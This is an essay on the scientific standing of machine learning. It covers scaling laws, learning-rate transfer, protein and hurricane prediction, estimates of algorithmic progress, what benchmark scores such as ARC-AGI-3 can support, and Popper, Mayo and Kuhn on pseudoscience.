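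The 2020 work also wrongly advised anyone with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and it did better with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate, which the 2020 study had not adjusted to the length of each run. The AdamW retests found a badly chosen learning rate in another popular recipe, so the blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is generous in treating the 2020 error as the one exception to a record of well-chosen settings.

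The correction to the 2020 advice helps the defence more than it hurts, because the advice was precise enough to test and one well-designed experiment showed that it was wrong. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges that nobody can yet derive a scaling law's exponent from the data and the network's design. Scaling laws predict well, but only by continuing a pattern, like Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them.

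### From loss to abilities

Loss less reliably predicts what a model can do, which is what people care about. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on some of the programming problems in HumanEval, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute, but admitted that other abilities were hard to predict. As in the example of ten-digit sums, a score can jump suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth.

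In late 2026 the chief scientists of two rival companies disagreed publicly about how much can be learned from a model's loss. Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers use perplexity, which is loss on a different scale, to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements as a first step. Kaplan (2026), who wrote the 2020 laws and now works at Anthropic, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

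A model's pretraining loss does not always predict how it will rank on benchmarks. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves in a rare disclosure") reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than a later model, o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

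This shows that ability cannot be inferred from pretraining loss alone, at least when comparing models that were trained very differently after pretraining. It does not refute the scaling laws, which concern only pretraining loss.

Forecasts that continue a trend over time are even less secure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's measurements for the evaluation group METR. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone extending the old trend for nine months would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 instead of nearly 0.12. A scaling law describes one training recipe and can't be used to predict when someone will invent a better one.

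### Learning rates from infinitely wide networks

The rules for moving a learning rate from a small network to a large one describe how the best learning rate changes with a network's width. They come from mathematical theory, so testing them shows more than whether a pattern continues.

A unit in a layer of width n multiplies n inputs by n parameters and adds up the products. At the start of training the parameters are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Starting values of about 1/√n therefore keep the sum about the same size at any width. Training changes the parameters in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes do not cancel, and their sum grows as n. To keep this sum from growing with width, each parameter's change has to shrink as 1/n. With an optimizer like AdamW, which changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, this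 means halving the learning rate of the inner layers whenever the width doubles.

Greg Yang and colleagues made this argument rigorous by studying networks as their width approaches infinity. They found that any way of scaling the settings that keeps the network stable and able to learn leads to one of two outcomes. In the "lazy" outcome, the inner layers keep responding to each picture almost as they did at random initialisation, and the network learns only by recombining those responses. In the "rich" outcome, the inner layers learn new features, as they do in useful networks. The scaling that produces the rich outcome also specifies how to adjust the learning rate.

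This gives a prediction that could easily be wrong. If 0.004 is the best learning rate for the inner layers at width 256, the best at width 4,096 should be a sixteenth of that, or 0.00025. In 2022 Yang and colleagues trained language models of several widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual scaling, but stayed nearly the same under the new scaling, which builds in the adjustment. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

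The theory does not fully explain this success, because it describes infinitely wide networks. The transfer works in practice only because the best settings stabilise at moderate widths, and researchers are still investigating why they do. Sceptics also say that trial and error or a much simpler calculation would have produced the same rule, and the short argument about cancelling products lends this some support. The theory's prediction still came true, even if the theory was more elaborate than it needed to be. Similar rules mattered in the dispute over Muon, where whether Muon kept its lead over AdamW depended on how Qiu and colleagues scaled the settings with width.

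### A theory in five strands

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues present such results as the beginnings of a theory. They call it "learning mechanics", after mechanics, the branch of physics that deals with forces and motion, and cite five strands of research as evidence for it.

One strand covers networks simple enough to solve exactly. For example, researchers can predict from equations that a network without nonlinear steps will learn the strongest patterns in its data first, and experiments match this prediction. Another strand covers limits such as infinite width. A third is the search for simple laws, including the scaling laws and the tendency of curvature to settle near 2/η. The fourth concerns how the best settings depend on one another. With the simplest optimizer, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples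 per batch leaves training almost unchanged. For optimizers like AdamW, theorists concluded that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. The last strand covers behaviour that very different networks share. For instance, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to make "falsifiable quantitative predictions" and simple, repeatable experiments to confirm every major step. Few sciences have material so easy to study, since researchers can record every parameter and every update in a network. The paper also describes what would refute one of its guiding ideas, that real networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones. If the idea is right, finite size should make a network cheaper but never improve its results. The idea would be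 wrong if finite size gave a benefit that nobody could get any other way. They admit that nobody has yet stated the idea precisely, so the test is less strict than it sounds.

The main objection is that the theory describes systems far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that it will take a long time to extend the theory to language models, but reply that theories of small parts are already useful, as the learning-rate rule shows. They also concede that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". Rahimi said nearly the same thing in 2017, though Simon and colleagues are much more hopeful about the remedy.

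Their paper is therefore good evidence against the claim that deep learning cannot have a predictive theory, but weak evidence about ordinary papers. The leaf group could use the theory to set the learning rate for a wider network, but not to find out whether the gate helps by ignoring the background, which is the sort of claim that most papers on new methods make. Simon and colleagues leave questions about what a network has learned mainly to interpretability research, which they compare to biology, while comparing their own work to physics.

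### Protein shapes nobody had published

Contests can also test a network on answers that do not yet exist in any dataset. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has done this for proteins every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape by experiment, or are about to, agree to keep it secret. The organisers release only the order of the amino acids, the teams submit their predicted shapes by a deadline, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

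This design prevents the problems that spoiled many language-model benchmarks. Teams can't train on unpublished shapes, or choose a method by repeatedly checking its score on them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 contest, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result. Its median was 87 even for the hardest proteins. Overfitting to old proteins could not have produced these results.

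### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricane forecasts are an even cleaner test, because the storm has not happened yet. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Franklin compared forecasts with the paths that storms took in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. Google DeepMind's model had smaller average errors than every other publicly available model in the comparison. It also beat the Center's official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days.

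On storm strength, however, the model only matched the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases did better than both. The model's forecasts also changed more from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost islands of Hawaii, the model had the smallest average track error. But Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and more steadily, which matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate an island.

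Reports of the model's lead in 2025 vary by source and ocean. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that AI models had beaten the official forecast at nearly every range that year. The Center's review, quoted by the Miami Herald (2026), credited DeepMind's model only with "slightly better short-range performance". For the eastern Pacific, however, The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* quotes the Center as finding that the model beat the official forecast at every range from 48 to 120 hours. A season also provides less evidence than its number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The 30% figure could easily shrink by the end of the year, but two seasons of strong results are unlikely to be luck.

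Live forecasts expose failures just as clearly. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model predicted storm tracks well, but according to Local 10 it was "absolutely atrocious" at predicting the storms' strength, worse than assuming the historical average. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that reduced this error by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 storms. Those storms were already over, so the correction has not yet been shown to work on new ones.

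Google has made its hurricane model freely available, so other forecasters can check it. In tests, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of the best existing methods, according to WGCU's *Hurricane model developed by Google boosted with artificial intelligence showing promise* (2026). Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes this as an extra day of warning.

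CASP and the hurricane season show that some networks can do what their developers claim, but not which parts of the networks are responsible. AlphaFold would still have won CASP if it had contained a useless component like the leaf group's gate.

### From success to science

Practical success is compatible with false explanations and with no explanation at all. This weakens the simpler defence that the research must be sound because the systems work. The alchemy speech was partly an attempt to block that argument, since alchemists had useful products too. LeCun's steam engines also count against it, because they worked before thermodynamics explained them.

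Success is stronger evidence for a theory when the theory predicted it and the prediction would probably have failed if the theory were false. Alchemical theory predicted that other metals could be turned into gold, but alchemists never managed it. The scaling laws correctly predicted GPT-4's loss, and the learning-rate rule correctly predicted which settings would suit much wider networks. Either prediction could have been visibly wrong. These successes distinguish machine learning from alchemy, but they support only the ideas that made the predictions, so GPT-4's success is not evidence for the theory of internal covariate shift.

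Another objection is that chip makers deserve the credit for the field's progress. Larger networks trained on more data usually score higher, so machine learning might have advanced even if its researchers had discovered very little. Testing this requires separating the effect of better methods from that of more computation.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

The usual measure of progress in training methods is the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as whatever reduces this amount. If reaching the same level took 6 × 10²⁴ operations last year and takes 10²⁴ this year, methods have become six times as efficient.

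Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the yearly rate. They first needed a single scale of ability, because old and new models rarely take the same tests. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

score = σ(α(A − D))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% that passes through 50% when A equals D. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

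They then assumed that ability depends on training compute C as

A = k·ln C + q

where q stands for the quality of the methods, including the training data. Three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods account for roughly half of the improvement.

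The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress in methods) to 50, depending on which Llama family is used to calculate k. The estimate also depends on benchmark scores, so if newer models' training data included more of the test questions, some of the apparent progress is contamination. Other estimates vary almost as much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a factor of 3 for 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025 from the models that needed the least compute for their ability. The higher figures measure how little compute later developers need to catch up, which is easier than being first.

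Direct experiments rule out the lowest estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolated a gap of about 77 times at the scale of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer. (Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives their figure as 91.) Better chips cannot explain a difference between two designs given the same amount of computation.

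These results also make it impossible to cleanly separate the contribution of better methods from that of more compute. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the invention would have helped much less if chips had not improved. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the 2026 methods with the 2025 budget, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent gain comes from the extra compute. Davidson expects this distortion to be small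 when companies measure their progress every few months.

Researchers also need computation to test ideas for better methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling experimental compute speeds up progress by 37% if research labour stays the same. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations in the pretraining of two well-known language models. For the innovations that took more compute to develop, the amount needed doubled every year, but Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically.

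Kaplan goes further than Ho and colleagues. 机器之心 reports him as saying that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in models' abilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Outsiders can't check that figure, and Anthropic has an interest in how governments use such figures, since some laws apply only to models above that threshold. The figure also excludes the experiments that preceded each training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

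The objection that all the progress came from better chips is therefore wrong, even though nobody knows the exact share that did. But progress in methods combines the effects of thousands of ideas, and a few of them, such as the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, may account for much of it. Efficiency could rise sixfold a year even if most papers contributed nothing, as long as researchers noticed the exceptions and built on them.

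## What philosophers say a benchmark score can support

The estimates of algorithmic progress and most claims about which model is best rest on benchmark scores, but they extend beyond the particular questions a benchmark contains. The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka examine the inference from scores to these broader claims in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026. They borrow their tools from psychology, where researchers have argued for decades about what an intelligence test shows about the person who takes it.

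### From a score to a claim

The smallest step, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call generalisation, is from the test examples to similar ones. The leaf network's score on its test photographs is a good estimate of its true accuracy on photographs from the same source if the test photographs are independent of the network (for instance, it did not train on them), they were drawn separately and at random from that source, and there are enough of them.

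Any bigger claim needs further assumptions, which they express as

M ∧ A → I

where M stands for the measured scores, A for the assumptions and I for the inference. The scores and the assumptions together imply the claim, and the scores alone do not. Suppose the leaf group says that its network is good at identifying trees. That follows from 91.2% only if the photographs cover the seasons and cameras that users will bring, and if all mistakes matter equally. Someone foraging for food would not accept the second assumption.

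Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers state the claim precisely, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. Researchers may have to repeat these steps several times. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the testing theorist Michael Kane's comparison of such an argument to a bridge, which fails if any one of its spans fails, so critics should look for the weakest assumption.

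### The four steps applied to ImageNet

Their main example is the claim that a model with a lower error on ImageNet is better at classifying images in general. Besides generalisation, the claim requires extrapolation, meaning the result carries over to other image benchmarks. It also requires what they call conceptualisation, meaning the benchmark captures what people understand by classifying images.

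Years of reuse had made ImageNet's test pictures less independent, but models kept their ranking on the rebuilt test set. The evidence on extrapolation is mixed. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues tried 16 ImageNet models on other image tasks and found that they ranked in nearly the same order. But absolute scores often drop sharply after small changes to the pictures. The gaps between models also shrank when experts gave each picture every label that fitted it.

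Conceptualisation has more obvious problems. Each ImageNet picture has one official label, although about a fifth of them have several plausible ones. The contest made up for this by allowing five guesses, which can produce odd scores. A model shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan". A model that names two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, even if the picture shows a dog in a street and every guess is reasonable.

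Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit the claim to rankings rather than scores, which matches the experimental findings of Recht and colleagues. Under the framework, the ranking claim is safer because it can be true even when scores do not transfer.

Drawing conclusions from low scores also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models predicted outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for grades. The data may explain the low score. The survey had almost 13,000 variables, a great many for so few families, and it missed some things that mattered. For example, interviewers later learned that one child with unexpectedly good grades had strong support from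 people outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, not that nobody can predict how lives turn out.

### One model with two scores

A 2026 test of AI agents shows how much a benchmark score can depend on unstated assumptions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal, so players must work out both by acting. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one setup and 70.3% with another, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

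The setups differ in the harness, the software that passes moves between model and game and controls what the model remembers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, the standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

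Both figures give credit for finishing levels in few actions, so neither is the share of games solved. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that a player who needs twice as many actions as the human baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. The penalty is quadratic, so a model that finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline would score 1/1.19², or about 70%. A model that matched people on most levels and never finished the rest could get the same score. The total therefore does not distinguish a slightly wasteful player from an unreliable one.

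Generalisation is the first inference to check. *Schema* (2026) reports that the organisers use 55 games for their own evaluations. Levels within a game share rules, so the sample size is best counted in games. If scores for each game lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.703, the standard error is at most √(0.703 × 0.297/55), or about 6 percentage points. For a score of 100% the same formula gives zero, which is too optimistic, because a model that fails one in twenty of all such games would still pass all 55 about 6% of the time.

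The other two conditions are harder to judge. ARC Prize keeps these games out of public view, but to test a closed model it has to send them to the company's servers. It had already tested earlier OpenAI models this way, and outsiders must trust that nothing from those sessions reached later training data. There is also no natural population of puzzle games to sample at random. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the 55, so even games from the same organisation differ by set.

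Suppose the claim is that Astra is better at these games than its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness. Astra scored 100% with a different one, so comparing the two figures would compare harnesses as well as models. When both use the standard harness, Fable leads by 10.9 points. If each model's scores varied as much as possible across games, that lead would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Game-by-game results would allow a paired comparison, which might well settle which model is better.

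ARC Prize uses the standard harness to treat all providers alike, but identical settings can still be unfair because, as with optimizers, they favour whichever competitor they happen to suit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, which tripled once the model could retain its reasoning and condense its history. With adapters, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%, and Astra's lead over it fell from 20.5 points to 2.5, though scores near the ceiling leave little room for a gap. A fair ranking of complete systems would give each model a harness that suits it, with similar effort spent on each.

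The 70.3% supports a comparison under one shared set of conditions, and it is strong evidence of progress because no sampling error could account for a rise from 0.51%, the best score in March, to 70.3% in November. The 100% supports the claim that Astra with OpenAI's memory software plays games of this kind at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A customer who would use that software anyway should care more about the second figure. The adapter also cost less for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at about $19,000 for its best run against $26,000 with the standard harness.

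The July scores could mislead sceptics, much as the results of the Fragile Families Challenge could. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which the model writes down a game's rules as a program, checks them against what it has seen and plans with them. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to its parameters. They reran games that scored below 80 with the model set to think harder and kept the better result, which raises the total somewhat but cannot explain the 82-point gain. Anyone who inferred from the July leaderboard that the model could not do such tasks had assumed, without evidence, that the leaderboard's harness gave it a fair chance.

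### Claims of general ability

The test's name can lead people to make a much larger claim, that a model with a high score has artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which is the result with the adapter, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke of the model as AGI.

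Raji and colleagues criticized this kind of inference in 2021. The title of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, alludes to a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. A benchmark, like any real museum, holds a finite collection that somebody chose. They conclude that a benchmark can faithfully represent a well-specified task, but that "general language understanding" and "general vision" are not well-specified. Using a wider range of questions does not solve this, because nobody has said what the questions should be a fair sample of.

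ARC-AGI-3 improves on the benchmarks these philosophers criticised because its designers specify what it tests: exploring, modelling an environment, setting goals and planning. Failure can also count against a claim of AGI, because a system that cannot learn games people learn easily, even with a suitable harness, cannot acquire every skill a human can. Success proves much less, since a system may learn 55 unfamiliar games and still fail to learn something else. ARC Prize is therefore preparing a fourth version, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

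Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model's success impressive but not proof of AGI, and considers the robustness of its abilities the main unknown. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra have since provided some evidence on extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback and says that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. One might have expected a model with a perfect score on games with unstated goals to do well at that. These are impressions collected by one commentator, but they suggest that inferring a game's goal and inferring a person's intention are separate abilities.

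Freiesleben and Zezulka share much of Raji and colleagues' suspicion but don't want to give up on testing general capabilities. People use language models for thousands of purposes and cannot test each one, so a score that predicted success across many of them would be valuable. They say this would require a theory of how the capability relates to other capabilities and to observable behaviour, and test questions drawn from the behaviour the theory identifies. Psychologists have found this hard to do for people, and nobody knows how well theories of human thinking apply to language models. Their position is more useful than rejecting general tests outright, because it specifies what designers of such a test would have to provide.

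### Exploration presented as confirmation

Ordinary papers on methods make a similar but smaller leap. In *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024), Herrmann, Lange and colleagues argue that most experiments in the field are exploratory but that researchers write them up as confirmatory. The inventors of a method usually don't fix the comparison in advance. They develop the method on some of the datasets they report, choose the rivals themselves, and know their own method far better than the others. One study of methods for predicting survival times found that almost any of them, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the performance measure and how the results were combined.

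If researchers presented exploratory work as exploratory, the leaf group could still publish its gate and its 91.2%. It would report that the gate did better on this dataset, under conditions the group chose while developing it, and leave the general claim for others to test. Herrmann and colleagues want many more "neutral" comparisons, in which existing methods are compared according to a plan fixed in advance, by researchers who have no method of their own to promote and about equal experience with each one tested. They point to a four-phase scheme from biostatistics, modelled on drug trials, in which researchers propose an idea, try it in a narrow setting, try it in a wide range of settings, and finally learn when to prefer it and when not to. The gate has reached the second phase, but a typical announcement of a new state of the art is written as if the method had completed the fourth.

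Conferences would have to change too. Herrmann and colleagues propose awards and dedicated tracks for experiments that aim only to improve understanding, as well as editors responsible for replication. Without changes like these, a group that honestly described its work as exploratory would probably lose out to one that didn't.

They are wary of making significance tests routine. A test assumes random draws from some population, and nobody can say what population a handful of public datasets represents. Here Freiesleben and Zezulka's sampling condition applies to the choice of datasets rather than to the examples within them. The leaf photographs may be a fair sample of their source even though the datasets are not a fair sample of any population.

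Herrmann and colleagues base their claim about "most" research on examples and earlier criticism, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the literature would fail to replicate. Neutral comparisons can also disagree. Wen's and Semenov's groups both compared existing optimizers carefully and found different winners. Herrmann and colleagues anticipate this by asking for replications and studies that combine the evidence. They also describe exploration and confirmation as the ends of a continuum and doubt that machine learning is mature enough for the strictest kind of confirmation.

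### Three kinds of rigour

Nguyen of Google DeepMind distinguishes three kinds of rigour that a field can have or lack. Conceptual rigour means using clear terms, and AI has no clear definitions of words such as "intelligence" and "understanding". Epistemic rigour means establishing knowledge through reproducible results, accurate predictions and explanations. Operational rigour means making systems that reliably meet a defined standard, and benchmarks are one of its main tools.

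When aeronautical engineers test an aircraft, they already have a theory that constrains how it can behave. Nguyen argues that in deep learning, operational rigour takes the place of this theoretical understanding. This can work because developers can repeatedly use the same measurements to evaluate and improve a system, which doctors cannot do with patients. Nguyen also points out that the imbalance is not inherent to AI. Early AI programs built from explicit rules were easy to follow step by step but failed outside carefully limited settings, so that period had more epistemic rigour and less operational success.

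GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this description. The operational achievement is clear, and ARC Prize's definition of AGI is an attempt at conceptual rigour. As Marcus complains, little is known about how the model succeeds, though ARC Prize observed that it recorded the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand.

Nguyen makes an exception for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. There, developers need to know what a very capable system will never do, even in situations that no test covers. A system with a perfect score on 55 games could still fail one game in twenty. That uncertainty hardly matters for puzzles, but it would be unacceptable if the question were whether a system would help someone attack a power grid. For such cases, Nguyen wants enough understanding to anticipate failures.

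### What an engineer can refuse

These writers agree that a benchmark score needs interpretation, and that a claim about a general ability is meaningless until someone defines that ability. None of them wants to abolish benchmarks. But a defender of the field might answer that the field's purpose is to build working systems, and that philosophers' standards for knowledge are irrelevant to it.

Much of that answer is reasonable. A hurricane forecaster does not need a theory of intelligence, an explanation of why a network works, or a hypothesis that its developers fixed in advance. Freiesleben and Zezulka allow for this by treating decisions separately from claims about the world. An energy company choosing between weather models has to ask whether its way of choosing reflects its own costs and benefits, treats different groups fairly, and has harmful side effects. It does not need to ask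 whether the better model "understands" weather.

Engineers still have to meet the conditions for generalisation, because a leaked or tiny test gives a wrong idea of how well a system will work in future use. Building things doesn't excuse an untuned baseline either. If the leaf group's gate does nothing, everyone who installs it adds a useless component, so the careless comparison fails by practical standards as well as scientific ones. Engineers may decline to test explanations, but then they have to label them as guesses, as Lipton and Steinhardt ask.

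## Philosophical tests for pseudoscience applied

Critics have called machine learning both alchemy and pseudoscience, and the two terms have a shared history. The earliest known use of "pseudo-science" in English is from 1796, when the historian James Pettit Andrew called alchemy a "fantastical pseudo-science". Philosophers who work on demarcation, the problem of telling science from pseudoscience, agree about nearly all the famous cases, such as astrology, homeopathy and creationism, but disagree about what makes them pseudosciences. Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher on whom Trosten relies, finds this odd and concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) that much work on the question remains.

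Philosophers have also applied the word "pseudoscience" to things as different as single statements and whole communities. Machine learning needs at least three separate judgments: one of a claim in a single paper, such as that the gate improves leaf recognition; one of a common practice, such as comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline; and one of the field as a whole.

### Popper and risky predictions

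In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Karl Popper traced his interest in distinguishing science from pseudoscience to Vienna in 1919. He once described to the psychologist Alfred Adler a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that a theory was weak if it could explain everything. Adler could attribute inferiority feelings both to a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and to a man who dies trying to save the child, so no behaviour could count against his theory. Einstein's theory of gravitation, in contrast, predicted that stars near the sun would seem to shift by a calculable amount, and it would have been refuted if photographs of an eclipse had shown no such shift.

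Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. He added that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people would have expected a different result without the theory. Supporters who rescue a refuted theory by adding special assumptions lower its scientific status.

Most claims that one method beats another pass this test easily. Wen and colleagues were able to refute several claims of doubled training speed only because the claims were specific enough to be wrong. Explanations often do worse. The leaf group says that its gate helps the network ignore the background. If the gate had lowered the score, the group could have said that it hides useful clues in the background, such as the grey table under most of the maples. Until the group predicts a result on unfamiliar backgrounds, its explanation is as hard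 to refute as Adler's. The internal covariate shift explanation was similarly hard to refute until Santurkar and colleagues chose ways to measure the shift.

Popper's criterion is lenient, though, since even astrologers have made plenty of definite predictions, which experiments have refuted. Popper answered that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its supporters refuse to accept a refutation, but this makes the test depend on how people behave rather than on the content of their claims. Popper also knew that pseudoscience "may happen to stumble on the truth", so the success of neural networks does not by itself show that research on them is scientific.

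### Mayo and the probability of catching an error

Popper wanted a test to be a serious attempt at refutation, but seriousness is hard to measure. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, uses probability instead. She holds that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. She calls such a test severe.

Suppose again that the leaf group's gate does nothing. The best of ten runs would still beat the baseline's average by at least 0.6 points 71% of the time. If the group instead compared the average of its ten runs with the average of ten baseline runs, a lead that large would appear less than 1% of the time. The claim is equally refutable in both cases and the margin is the same, but only the second comparison is a severe test, because a useless gate would probably fail it.

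A test that is severe against one error may be useless against another. Averaging ten runs, for example, guards against luck but not against unequal tuning. A severe test does not always require many runs. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss concerned a single run, but it was precise enough that it would probably have failed if the scaling law behind it were wrong.

Mayo applies her standard to particular inquiries rather than whole fields. This suits machine learning well, because a single label for a paper can hide differences in how well its claims are supported. The leaf group's paper, for example, may give good evidence that its network scores about 91%, weak evidence that the gate is responsible, and no evidence that the gate works by ignoring the background.

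### Kuhn, puzzles and crafts

Thomas Kuhn thought Popper had mistaken rare scientific revolutions for ordinary science. In his chapter of *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Kuhn describes most research as puzzle-solving. Scientists take the current theory for granted and use it to work on a problem, such as identifying an unknown chemical. If they fail, their colleagues blame them and not the theory. Puzzle-solving requires shared standards for deciding when a puzzle is solved.

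Astrology had a theory and made predictions, and astrologers admitted that many of their predictions failed. They blamed inaccurate tables or uncertain birth times, and Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in that, since doctors and weather forecasters make similar excuses. But astrologers had no way to learn from a failure, because each one had too many possible causes, most of them beyond their knowledge or control. An astronomer whose prediction failed could take new measurements or adjust the theory. Kuhn classed astrology as a craft, like the engineering and medicine of earlier times, and argued that it would have remained one even if the stars did govern people's lives.

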